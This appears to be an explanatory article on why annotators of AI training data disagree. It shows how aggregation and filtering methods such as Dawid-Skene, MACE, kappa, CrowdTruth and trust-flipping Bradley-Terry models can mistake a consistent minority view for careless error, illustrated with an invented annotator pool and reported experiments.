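# Minority Views and Annotator Error in AI Training Data, and How Max-Min Objectives Amplify the Error

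## What annotators are asked for and why they disagree

Developers of artificial intelligence hire people, called annotators, to label, rate or compare items, and use their answers to train and test models. An annotator might identify the plant species in a photograph, rate an online comment or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Several annotators often answer the same question, and they often disagree. Some of those who disagree with the majority answered carelessly, misread the task or lacked a fact they needed. Others understood the question but hold a value that most annotators do not share. Both kinds of disagreement look the same in a table of answers, so a developer who wants to discard the mistakes and keep the minority views needs another way to tell them apart.

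### From judgments to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. A model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including abuse, so developers train it further on human judgments. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their answers. Third, a separate model, called the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict how highly people would rate any output. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further to make it more likely to produce outputs that score well.

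Annotators can also label a single item as, for example, "harmful" or "not harmful", and a developer can train a classifier directly on those labels. For a chatbot's replies, comparisons are more common. The annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons are more common because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

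Most reward models turn comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that the formula assumes each item has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise.

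The formula does not record who made each choice. Suppose 70% of the answers favour reply A. The fitted lead is about 0.85 points whether every annotator wavers and picks A seven times in ten, or 70 annotators in 100 always pick A and the other 30 always pick B. Halpern and colleagues say the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth. Many developers also take a majority vote before they fit the scores, which removes the 30% from the reward model's training data.

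The last step can widen the gap. It trains the language model to maximise average reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. In the idealised case analysed by Halpern and colleagues, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If A's reward is 0.85 points higher than B's, β = 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.3, and β = 5 by about 70. A moderate split among annotators can therefore lead the model to give the same reply almost every time. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same annotator answers.

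Experiments on real data support the worry about the scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two sets of human comparisons and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. The models favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual answer instead of the majority vote did not fix this.

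### Five causes of disagreement

Such splits are common. After setting aside pairs of replies where no annotator had more than a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences on 39% of the pairs in one of the two data sets, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each.

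Researchers have classified the reasons annotators disagree in several ways. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues studied labels for offensive tweets in *Why Don't You Do It Right?* and distinguished subjectivity, sloppiness and a lack of context. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) groups the causes into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. A developer who must decide which answers to keep needs to sort the causes by remedy, which gives five: carelessness, misread instructions, missing knowledge, ambiguous items and different values.

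The mildest form of carelessness is a lapse. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tired annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but marks the claim false. Asking again will usually correct the mistake. An annotator whose answers do not depend on the item's content is careless in the full sense and needs replacing. Repeating a question will expose someone who clicks at random, but not someone who always clicks "not harmful", because that person will give the same answer again.

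Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their annotation. AI-generated answers follow the item's content, so they can pass for diligent work. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) puts them in a separate category because the problem is who or what answered, which may not show in the answer.

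Other annotators pay attention but misunderstand the task. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about annotation projects, and one described coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because witnesses and lawyers interrupted each other, the coders could not tell whether to mark an exchange once or three times. An annotator who has settled on the wrong rule will apply it again on a second pass, so repetition does not help, but a clearer instruction does. The project decided to code larger stretches of text. The researchers expected this to raise agreement, but it lost the count of how often a reference recurred.

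Disagreement caused by missing knowledge is just as stable when annotators repeat the task. In another illustration from Chew and colleagues, two annotators judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and the other marks it false both times. Using a better-informed annotator removes this disagreement, but an instruction does so only if it supplies the missing fact.

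Annotators sometimes disagree because the item itself is unclear. In the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be what talks. The same careful person may read an ambiguous item differently from one week to the next, so repeating the question can reveal the ambiguity but cannot resolve it. An instruction can set a convention for such cases, and more context may resolve them, but expertise seldom does. If the item lacks the necessary information, Harvey and colleagues recommend reprocessing or dropping it.

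The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in values. Suppose two people read "You're being ridiculous", and one calls it offensive while the other does not. On a second reading, each gives the same answer as before. Neither has made a slip or is missing a fact. Their answers would match if an instruction defined such remarks as offensive or not offensive, but they would then be applying somebody else's standard, and their own views would still differ.

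Researchers disagree about whether developers should want such a rule. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the possible remedies for subjectivity. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, want developers to keep this kind of disagreement and study it. They retell how a project classified television programmes by violence. Its researchers pursued agreement so intently that their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series. The coders' high agreement showed only that they had followed the rules, and few viewers would agree with the result.

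The share of disagreement due to each cause depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that starts with counting how often a name occurs in a document, where any dissent is a mistake, and ends with tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people must draw on their own experience and beliefs. They add that mistakes occur at every point on the scale.

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs of chatbot replies on which annotators disagreed, and concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the researchers inferred the reasons from the replies, and three of them who classified the same pairs independently agreed only moderately. Their scheme also has no category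 for inattentive annotators; its "errors" are faults in the replies that some annotators missed or minded less. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with a long and a short reply, any resulting disagreement would look like a difference of taste about length.

Asking annotators to review their disagreements gives a better view of the causes. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on toxic comments, annotators went back over their disagreements and classified them. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and recognised that some differing answers were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations that the annotators accepted as valid. So a good part of the apparent disagreement was not real, though the combined figure does not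 separate errors from compatible answers.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing annotators' answers with their own earlier answers as well as with each other's, to separate differences of view from error and difficulty. Asking the same question again reveals unstable answers, but a misread instruction, a missing fact or a minority value can each lead an annotator to disagree with the others consistently.

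### Evidence, extension and authority

Whether a dissenting answer is an error depends on why the developer asked for it, even when the cause of the dissent is known. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator can play.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot judge millions of outputs themselves. Any judgment the designers would not have made is by definition an error, including a minority view they do not share. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project largely worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

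In the evidence model, annotators tell developers something they do not already know. If the question is factual, such as what dose of a medicine is safe, an error is a false answer, and the majority can be wrong. If the question is what a community finds offensive, dissenting answers are part of the finding, because the developers want to know what share of people say yes. The errors to worry about are then a skewed sample and annotators who misreport their own views. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to the evidence model than InstructGPT is. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

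In the authority model, annotators help to decide how the system should behave, and their answers count because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He argues that even ratings of harmfulness are often better described as decisions than as witnesses' reports of harm, because many prompts are so open-ended and many cases so hard. A company can defer to annotators it pays and instructs, much as governments set up independent agencies and then let them decide for themselves. The model requires the annotators to be a random or representative sample of the population, a condition that few existing data sets meet. When it is met, a dissenting answer is a vote, though it can still be an error if the annotator misclicks or if the answer has nothing to do with any reasonable idea of harm.

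An annotator might mark a joke about a religion as harmful when most others do not. For a company that wants its own policy applied, this label may be a mistake to correct. A researcher estimating public opinion would count it, and under the authority model it would count as one representative's vote. A label given without reading the joke is useless in all three roles. Developers can therefore agree on how to handle careless annotators even if they disagree about how to handle the rest.

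Developers seldom state which role they intend. OpenAI told InstructGPT annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Some annotators will then guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, and Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low. Coyne would choose the role question by question: extension for matters of style, evidence for factual accuracy and for what a community finds offensive, and authority for political controversy. "Harmful" is hard to assign to one role because it mixes facts about consequences with judgments about which consequences matter.

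### Two opposite risks

Coyne also describes how minority views get lost when a developer wants to learn what a population thinks but uses methods that suit the extension model, such as removing outliers or averaging answers. Many quality checks score an annotator's competence by agreement with a consensus answer, so attentive annotators with minority views can score badly.

Other developers try to protect minorities by training with a max-min objective, which maximizes the result for the worst-off group or, equivalently, minimizes the largest loss of any group. A group is a set of annotators whom the developer treats as sharing one standard of judgment, because of their demographics or because they give similar answers. Coyne cites a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritizes groups with worse cumulative loss, and reads their egalitarian defence of it as an appeal to authority.

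A group can also have a high loss because its members answer carelessly, and a training objective based only on the loss will protect that group in the same way. A developer may therefore discard a minority's views as noise, or give careless answers more weight because they look like a minority's views.

A small invented pool of annotators makes both dangers concrete. One hundred people judge a long series of items as "harmful" or "not harmful".

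| Annotators | Number | How they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | Report the majority view 95% of the time |
| Minority | 15 | Hold the opposite view to the majority on 25% of items and the same view on the rest; report their own group's view 95% of the time |
| Random | 3 | Answer at random, whatever the item |
| Constant | 2 | Always answer "not harmful" |

The majority view is "not harmful" on 70% of items. The minority takes the opposite view on 25% of items, which are the contested items. A developer who hired these hundred people would see their answers but not the left-hand column of the table.

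## How competence models score annotators and misjudge a consistent minority

A developer who has only the annotators' answers can still estimate which annotators were careful by assuming that every item has one correct answer. Under that assumption, careful annotators should tend to agree with each other, and one who often disagrees with the rest is probably careless or badly informed. Two statisticians turned this idea into a method for medical records in 1979, and many of the tools developers now use to score annotators derive from it.

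### One hidden answer and a table of errors for each person

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when the true answer is unknown. In their example, five anaesthetists used a standard form about each of 45 patients to grade the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded them once, so each patient received seven grades.

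The model assumes that each patient has a true grade, which nobody observes. A share π_k of all patients have true grade k. Each anaesthetist j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j gives grade l to a patient whose true grade is k. The model also assumes that the anaesthetists' errors are independent among patients with the same true grade, so one anaesthetist's mistake does not make another's more likely.

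Estimating all this looks circular. Anyone who knew the true grades could fill in the confusion matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the confusion matrices could work out the likely true grades. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a rough guess and improves each half in turn. A natural first guess is that a patient with five 2s among seven grades has a five-in-seven chance of truly being a 2. Write q_i(k) for the current probability that patient i has true grade k, y_ij for the grade that anaesthetist j gave this patient, and N for the number of patients. The maximisation step re-estimates the shares and the confusion matrices:

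π_k = (1/N) × Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(k, l) = [sum of q_i(k) over the patients whom j graded l] / [sum of q_i(k) over all patients]

This is ordinary counting, except that a patient with a 60% chance of being a 2 counts as 0.6 of a 2. The expectation step then uses the new matrices to update the probabilities for each patient:

q_i(k) = π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m [π_m × Π_j θ_j(m, y_ij)]

The numerator is the share of patients with grade k, multiplied by each anaesthetist's probability of giving the grade they gave if the true grade were k. The denominator adds up this product for every possible grade, so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplication is valid only if the anaesthetists' errors are independent. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure", but it can stop short of the best solution, as *Noisy-Label Calibration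 with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same data. They estimated that when a patient's true grade is 1, the anaesthetist who graded the forms three times gives the correct grade 86% of the time and a grade of 2 another 10% of the time. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model left almost no doubt about the true grade. Patient 3 was an exception, with a 61% chance of being grade 2 and a 39% chance of being grade 1.

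The annotators' answers alone don't determine which side of a yes-or-no question is correct. Suppose someone swaps "harmful" and "not harmful" in every hidden answer and swaps the rows of every confusion matrix to match. The new model fits the annotators' answers equally well, but now every conscientious annotator is consistently wrong. This is why the conditions that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* gives for recovering a two-answer model include choosing between these orientations in advance, along with independent errors and at least three informative annotators. Pullin and colleagues make this choice by starting with a mild assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. In practice, the model therefore treats as correct whichever answers make most annotators look better than chance.

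### From error rates to vote weights

For yes-or-no questions, a simpler version of the model replaces the confusion matrix with one number per annotator. This is the accuracy p, the probability of giving the correct answer whichever answer that is. Suppose an annotator votes "harmful". The vote has probability p if the item is harmful and 1 − p if it is not, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "harmful" by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each vote therefore adds a weight

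w = ln(p / (1 − p))

to the side that the annotator chose. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the side with the larger total wins. An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right half the time has a weight of 0. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the vote counts for the other side.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is optimal when votes are independent and each voter's accuracy is known. With more than two possible answers, the weight becomes ln(pm/(1 − p)), where m is the number of wrong answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses this form to combine answers from several language models. On a four-point scale, someone who is right half the time gets a weight of about 1.1, because random guessing would be right only a quarter of the time.

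*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that when all annotators are equally accurate, they all get the same weight and a plain majority vote is the best rule. Weighting can only help when annotators differ in accuracy and the developer has sound estimates of the differences. The developer doesn't start with those estimates, but *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simple way to get them from the answers themselves. The developer takes a vote, scores each annotator against the result, reweights the votes and repeats the vote. Such a procedure measures an annotator's accuracy as agreement with the consensus answer, which the annotators with the largest weights influence most.

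### Guessing habits and difficult items

Researchers in language technology often use MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a relative of the Dawid-Skene model. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it to catch online workers who rush through tasks to maximise their pay (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013). Some of these workers answer at random, and others always choose the same answer, often the first on the list.

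MACE describes how each answer comes about. Every item has a true answer, and all possible answers are equally likely at the start. On each item an annotator either tries, with probability θ, or guesses. An annotator who tries gives the true answer. One who guesses draws an answer from a personal habit ξ, such as "always the first option" or "each option equally often", and the habit is the same for every item. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

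P(correct) = θ + (1 − θ) × ξ(correct answer)

MACE's competence score, θ, is usually lower than the annotator's accuracy because lucky guesses do not count towards it. Someone who always answers "not harmful" might be right on 70% of items and still score 0, because MACE can attribute every answer to habit.

Hovy and colleagues knew that people who try sometimes fail, but they left this out of MACE to keep the model small, so that it would not fit coincidences in the data. They also found that the scores improved when they assumed at the outset that annotators either try or do not care, with few in between. Because of these choices, MACE treats an answer that departs from the consensus as a guess, even when the annotator tried and reached a different answer. Researchers in this field often call every such departure "spam", and some exclude annotators whose MACE score falls below a threshold.

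Other models account for item difficulty. GLAD, for example, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an ease β. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the resulting chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). On a very hard item, β is close to 0 and everyone's chance is close to 50%, so a wrong answer does little to lower an annotator's estimated ability. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how sharply an item separates good annotators from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. Such models can penalize dissent less by treating a contested item as hard. But two groups may both find an item easy and confidently give opposite answers, which a model with one correct answer per item cannot represent.

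### Gains on questions with one right answer

Many questions have a single right answer, and on those the models usually beat a majority vote. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had already answered. MACE recovered 93% of the correct answers, and majority vote 90%, when annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The figures were 94% and 93% when annotators judged which of two events happened first. Both methods reached 99% on the meaning of an ambiguous word, because almost every annotator was right almost every time.

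MACE's competence scores were a bigger improvement than its answers. Hovy and colleagues knew how often each annotator had matched the experts, so they could check the scores directly. The scores from MACE's best version correlated with true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators. They also objected to filtering annotators by agreement. Removing the annotator who agrees least always raises the average agreement of those who remain, however good that person's work was, so a developer who relies on that average has no reason to stop until one annotator is left.

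MACE's advantage over majority vote grows when many annotators are careless. Hovy and colleagues simulated 20 annotators, of whom up to ten gave the right answer 95% of the time and the rest clicked at random or always chose the first option. MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority vote did to recover the correct answers.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) uses simulations to study another factual task, assigning products to price-index categories. In one simulation, two of twelve annotators were adversaries, and annotators missed products that belonged in a category more often than they included products that didn't. With three answers per item, the Dawid-Skene model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority vote and a vote that weighted each annotator by a single reliability score both recovered 79.4%. The model did better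 because it estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each true answer. In another simulation with no adversaries, it outperformed both votes by only 3.0 to 3.5 points. Such simulations favor the model because they give each item one true answer, but the direction of the result matches Hovy and colleagues' tests on real annotators.

Weighting votes by accuracy lets a few good annotators outvote a less accurate majority. An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, while three who are each right 72.5% of the time have a combined weight of 2.91. This is sensible for a question like whether a product is a dairy item, because it lets one well-informed person overrule three who are guessing about half the time.

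### The minority in the example pool

The same two accuracies appear in the pool of one hundred annotators introduced earlier, where nobody is better informed than anyone else. The 80 majority members are numerous enough to make their view the consensus answer on practically every item. A minority member gives the consensus answer 95% of the time where the two groups agree, but only by a slip, 5% of the time, on the contested quarter of items. Agreement with the consensus is therefore

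0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%

The constant annotators agree with the majority on the 70% of items where the majority view is "not harmful". The table gives the agreement and vote weight for each kind of annotator, first for all items and then for the contested items alone. It assumes the majority view is "not harmful" on 70% of the contested items too.

| Annotator | Agreement, all items | Vote weight | Agreement, contested items only | Vote weight |
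|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Minority | 72.5% | 0.97 | 5% | −2.94 |
| Constant | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Over all items, a minority member gets about a third of a majority member's weight, barely more than someone who never reads the items. If one majority member and three minority members judge the same contested item honestly, the majority member's answer wins, with a weight of 2.94 against the other three's combined weight of 2.91. This is the same arithmetic that let one expert overrule three guessers, but here it is applied to a difference of opinion.

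A minority member's score depends on which items the developer chooses, even if the member is equally careful on all of them. If a share c of the items is contested, the member agrees with the consensus on a share 0.95 − 0.9c of all items. With no contested items, minority and majority members score the same. When about 28% of items are contested, a minority member scores the same as the constant annotator, and at 50%, the same as the random one.

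The full Dawid-Skene model and MACE distinguish the minority from the constant annotator. A constant annotator's confusion matrix has the same entries for both true answers, so their vote multiplies the likelihood of each answer by the same factor and doesn't affect the result. MACE gives this annotator a competence of 0. But both models still score minority members lower than majority members. If contested items are spread evenly over both answers, MACE's formula gives 72.5% = θ + (1 − θ)/2 for a minority member, so their competence θ is 0.45. For a majority member, θ is 0.90. MACE would therefore estimate that the minority member guesses on 55% of items and the majority member on 10%, although both misreport their own view on 5%.

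The right-hand columns of the table show the results when the developer collects labels only for contested items, perhaps by sending disputed items back for a second round. A minority member now matches the consensus 5% of the time and gets a weight of −2.94. Both kinds of careless annotator rank higher. The negative weight also reverses the minority's votes, so when a minority member answers "harmful", the model adds 2.94 to the score for "not harmful". MACE would ignore these votes instead of reversing them, because its competence score is a probability and cannot fall below 0.

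A more complex simulation gives the same result. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, each with an individual rate of random answering. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five answers. As the share of items on which the two groups held opposite views increased, majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model, MACE and two other established methods continued to recover the majority's view but recovered the minority's view less and less often.

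MACE's competence scores were also poor, correlating with the annotators' true competence at only 0.58 on average. A model that Ivey and colleagues built to allow each group its own correct answer reached 0.81 on the same data, so sparse answers do not explain all of MACE's shortfall. The researchers warn that a developer could look at such scores and mistake good but divided annotators for poor ones.

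The comparison is harder to interpret on real data because nobody knows who was careful. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to the two DICES data sets, in which people rated conversations with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The model assigned more than 99% probability to its answer on 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other, although the raters were often split. It also estimated that raters label truly safe conversations correctly only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance, and truly unsafe ones 78% to 83% of the time. According to the paper, the model treated legitimate disagreement over the rarer answer, "safe", as incompetence.

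That explanation is plausible but incomplete. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality checks had marked 19 of the smaller data set's 123 raters as spammers. If the analysis included them, some of the apparent incompetence was real. The model's near-certainty matters more, because a developer who trains on its output will see almost no trace of the split, whether it came from values or from carelessness.

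### Trust, ignore or flip

Developers of chatbots work mostly with comparisons, and reliability scores have reached those too. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train simulated robots from experts' choices between two recorded attempts at a task. Their method adds one number per expert, a trust value α, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(expert k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k × (r(A) − r(B))))

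With α = 1, this is the ordinary formula. With α near 0, the formula treats the expert's choices as close to coin tosses whatever the rewards are, so they have almost no influence on the reward model. With a negative α, the formula gives the expert a higher probability of choosing the worse attempt, so each choice of B counts as evidence that A is better.

The method learns the trust values and the rewards at the same time. Training raises an expert's trust value when they choose the attempt that currently has the higher reward and lowers it when they choose the other. Larger reward gaps and larger prediction errors produce larger changes. Trust tends to become positive for experts who mostly agree with the rewards being learned, stay near 0 for those who answer at random, and become negative for those who consistently disagree.

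Like Dawid and Skene's model, this one has a mirror-image solution. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the task badly. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all rewards at zero and trusting all experts equally. The first updates then follow the larger side, and later updates reinforce it. They call this a "majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In their tests, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, and the reversed ranking in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three adversaries.

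When most annotators are reliable, flipping an adversary's answers improves training. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, a robot trained with three reliable experts and one adversary succeeded about 85% of the time. The best rival method reached roughly half that, and two others barely learned anything. An adversary can even be more useful than a random expert, because consistently wrong answers reveal the right ones and random answers carry no information. In a walking task with two reliable experts and two random ones, the score after 500 comparisons was 263 when a fifth expert was also random and 533 when the fifth was an adversary.

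The obvious case for flipping labels is an annotator who deliberately sabotages the data. A more ordinary case is an annotator who reads the scale backwards and always picks the worse reply, thinking the task is to mark the one to discard. Both annotators have the answer the developer wants in mind but record its exact opposite, so inverting their labels repairs the data.

A sincere dissenter can make the same choices as an annotator who reverses their answers. Suppose most annotators like detailed replies and one person consistently prefers brief ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the method would assign this person a negative trust value and count each choice of a brief reply as a vote for detail, so the developer would record the opposite of what the person thinks. The experts in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments were all simulated, and they followed one true reward, reversed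 it or ignored it. None had a different goal, so the experiments could not show this harm.

Whether the flip is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. In the example pool, reversing a minority member's answer to a contested item predicts the majority view 95% of the time. A developer who uses annotators as an extension of the company's own judgment, in Coyne's sense, might reasonably accept the flip if the majority shares that judgment. It is indefensible when the developer has asked people for their own views. Hiring more minority members would then make the problem worse, because the method would count each added dissenting vote as support for the majority. This would continue until the minority outnumbered the majority, at which point the method would reverse the other group's votes instead.

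Most minorities disagree with the majority on only some subjects, which makes outright reversal less likely. Hosseini and colleagues tested an adversarial expert who reversed answers on a random quarter or half of the comparisons, and the method gave this expert a trust value near 0 or slightly above it. A minority member who dissents on 25% of items would probably get a similar value and lose influence on every subject, including those on which the whole pool agrees. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one trust value per expert cannot capture expertise that varies with context. This limitation matters beyond robotics because RE-PO and RGPO, related methods they also describe, estimate annotators' reliability when training language models and give less influence to answers that seem unreliable.

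### Errors that arrive together

The independence assumption fails in these cases. The one-parameter model gives each of the 15 minority members a 27.5% chance of error on each item and treats their errors as independent. If that were true, at least 14 of them would depart from the consensus on the same item about once in six million items. In the pool, this happens on about one item in five, because the minority members are all reporting the same view.

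A developer can see the pattern in the answers without knowing who belongs to which group. Two minority members give the same answer on 90.5% of items, as often as two majority members. Two people who err independently 27.5% of the time would match on only about 60%. Comparing annotators with each other, instead of with the consensus, would reveal this discrepancy. The Dawid-Skene model and MACE cannot use it because they allow only one hidden answer per item and treat anything that answer does not explain as individual error. Models that allow several correct answers start from this discrepancy.

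However, correlated departures can come from shared error rather than a sincere minority view. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example of three language models that vote on a yes-or-no question. Two of them share much of their training data and their instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When both are wrong in the example, a method that assumes independence counts their votes as separate pieces of evidence and arrives at the wrong answer, even when it starts from the exact error rates of all three models.

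Human annotators can form such blocs too. The two constant annotators in the pool agree with each other on every item, more often than any two minority members do. A developer can catch them because their answers never change. People who have misread the same instruction, or who paste in answers from the same chatbot, are harder to catch because they depart from the consensus together on only some items, as a group with its own values would.

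## What annotator filters remove in practice

Testing whether a filter removes careless annotators or dissenting ones requires data in which someone has already identified the careless ones by other means, and such data are scarce. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 data sets for a comparison of filters and could use only two. Many of the others did not record which annotators were careless. Some research teams no longer had the answers they had thrown out, and three had each removed only one annotator.

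One of the two usable sets is DICES-350, the smaller DICES set, in which all 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, flagged 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers for faults such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

The other is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) asked them about pay, privacy and rejected work. The researchers set looser entry requirements than is usual on the site to reach workers whom other projects exclude. Two of the researchers then checked the written answers for signs of spam, such as incoherent text, text copied from the question or identical text from several respondents. Fleisig and colleagues used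 16 rating questions from this survey and counted 40 respondents (19%) as spammers. Because the spam labels came from the written answers, they are a fairly independent check on filters that use only the ratings.

### Kappa and CrowdTruth

Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator using MACE's competence estimate, Cohen's kappa and the CrowdTruth worker score. The last two depend more directly on agreement than MACE's estimate does. They then removed growing numbers of the lowest scorers and, for comparison, removed annotators at random.

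Cohen's kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example pool of one hundred annotators, two majority members agree on 90.5% of items. Each answers "not harmful" 68% of the time, so they would agree on 56.5% by chance, and their kappa is 0.78. A constant annotator agrees with a majority member on 68% of items, which is the same as the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.

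The filter scores each person by their average kappa with everyone else. In the example pool, this is about 0.68 for a majority member, 0.41 for a minority member and 0 for both kinds of careless annotator. A developer who removes the five lowest scorers removes exactly the five careless people. The next fifteen lowest scorers are all minority members, so a developer who removes 20% of the pool keeps only the majority.

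CrowdTruth starts from the idea that disagreement often comes from an ambiguous item, so an annotator should lose less credit for dissenting on one. Apart from some normalising terms, it calculates a worker quality score (WQS) for annotator i as follows:

WQS(i) = WUA(i) × WWA(i)

WUA(i) = Σ_u sim(i, u) × UQS(u)

WWA(i) = Σ_j Σ_u sim(i, j, u) × WQS(j) × UQS(u)

UQS(u) measures how much annotators agree on item u. WUA compares annotator i's answer on each item with everyone else's combined answers, and WWA compares it with the answer of every other annotator j individually, giving more weight to annotators with high scores. Since the scores depend on each other, the program recalculates them until they stop changing.

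When annotators pick one label each, sim(i, j, u) is 1 if two of them chose the same label and 0 if they did not. An annotator's similarity to the combined answers can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On a contested item in the example pool, about 80 people give one answer and 20 the other, so the similarity is 0.97 for someone in the majority and 0.24 for someone in the minority. The allowance for ambiguity does little to offset this. About 68% of all pairs of annotators still agree on a contested item, compared with 87% on an uncontested one, so the contested item keeps most of its weight.

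### Gains that end after a few removals

Fleisig and colleagues first measured how accurately each filter separated spammers from genuine annotators. Genuine annotators make up 85% of the people in DICES-350 and 81% of those in the survey, so removing nobody already achieves that accuracy. Removing a spammer raises accuracy, and removing a genuine annotator lowers it by the same amount. A filter is therefore more accurate than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

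On DICES-350, MACE and kappa passed this test as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody at any cut-off. However few people a filter removed, at least half were people the survey's own researchers had not flagged as spammers.

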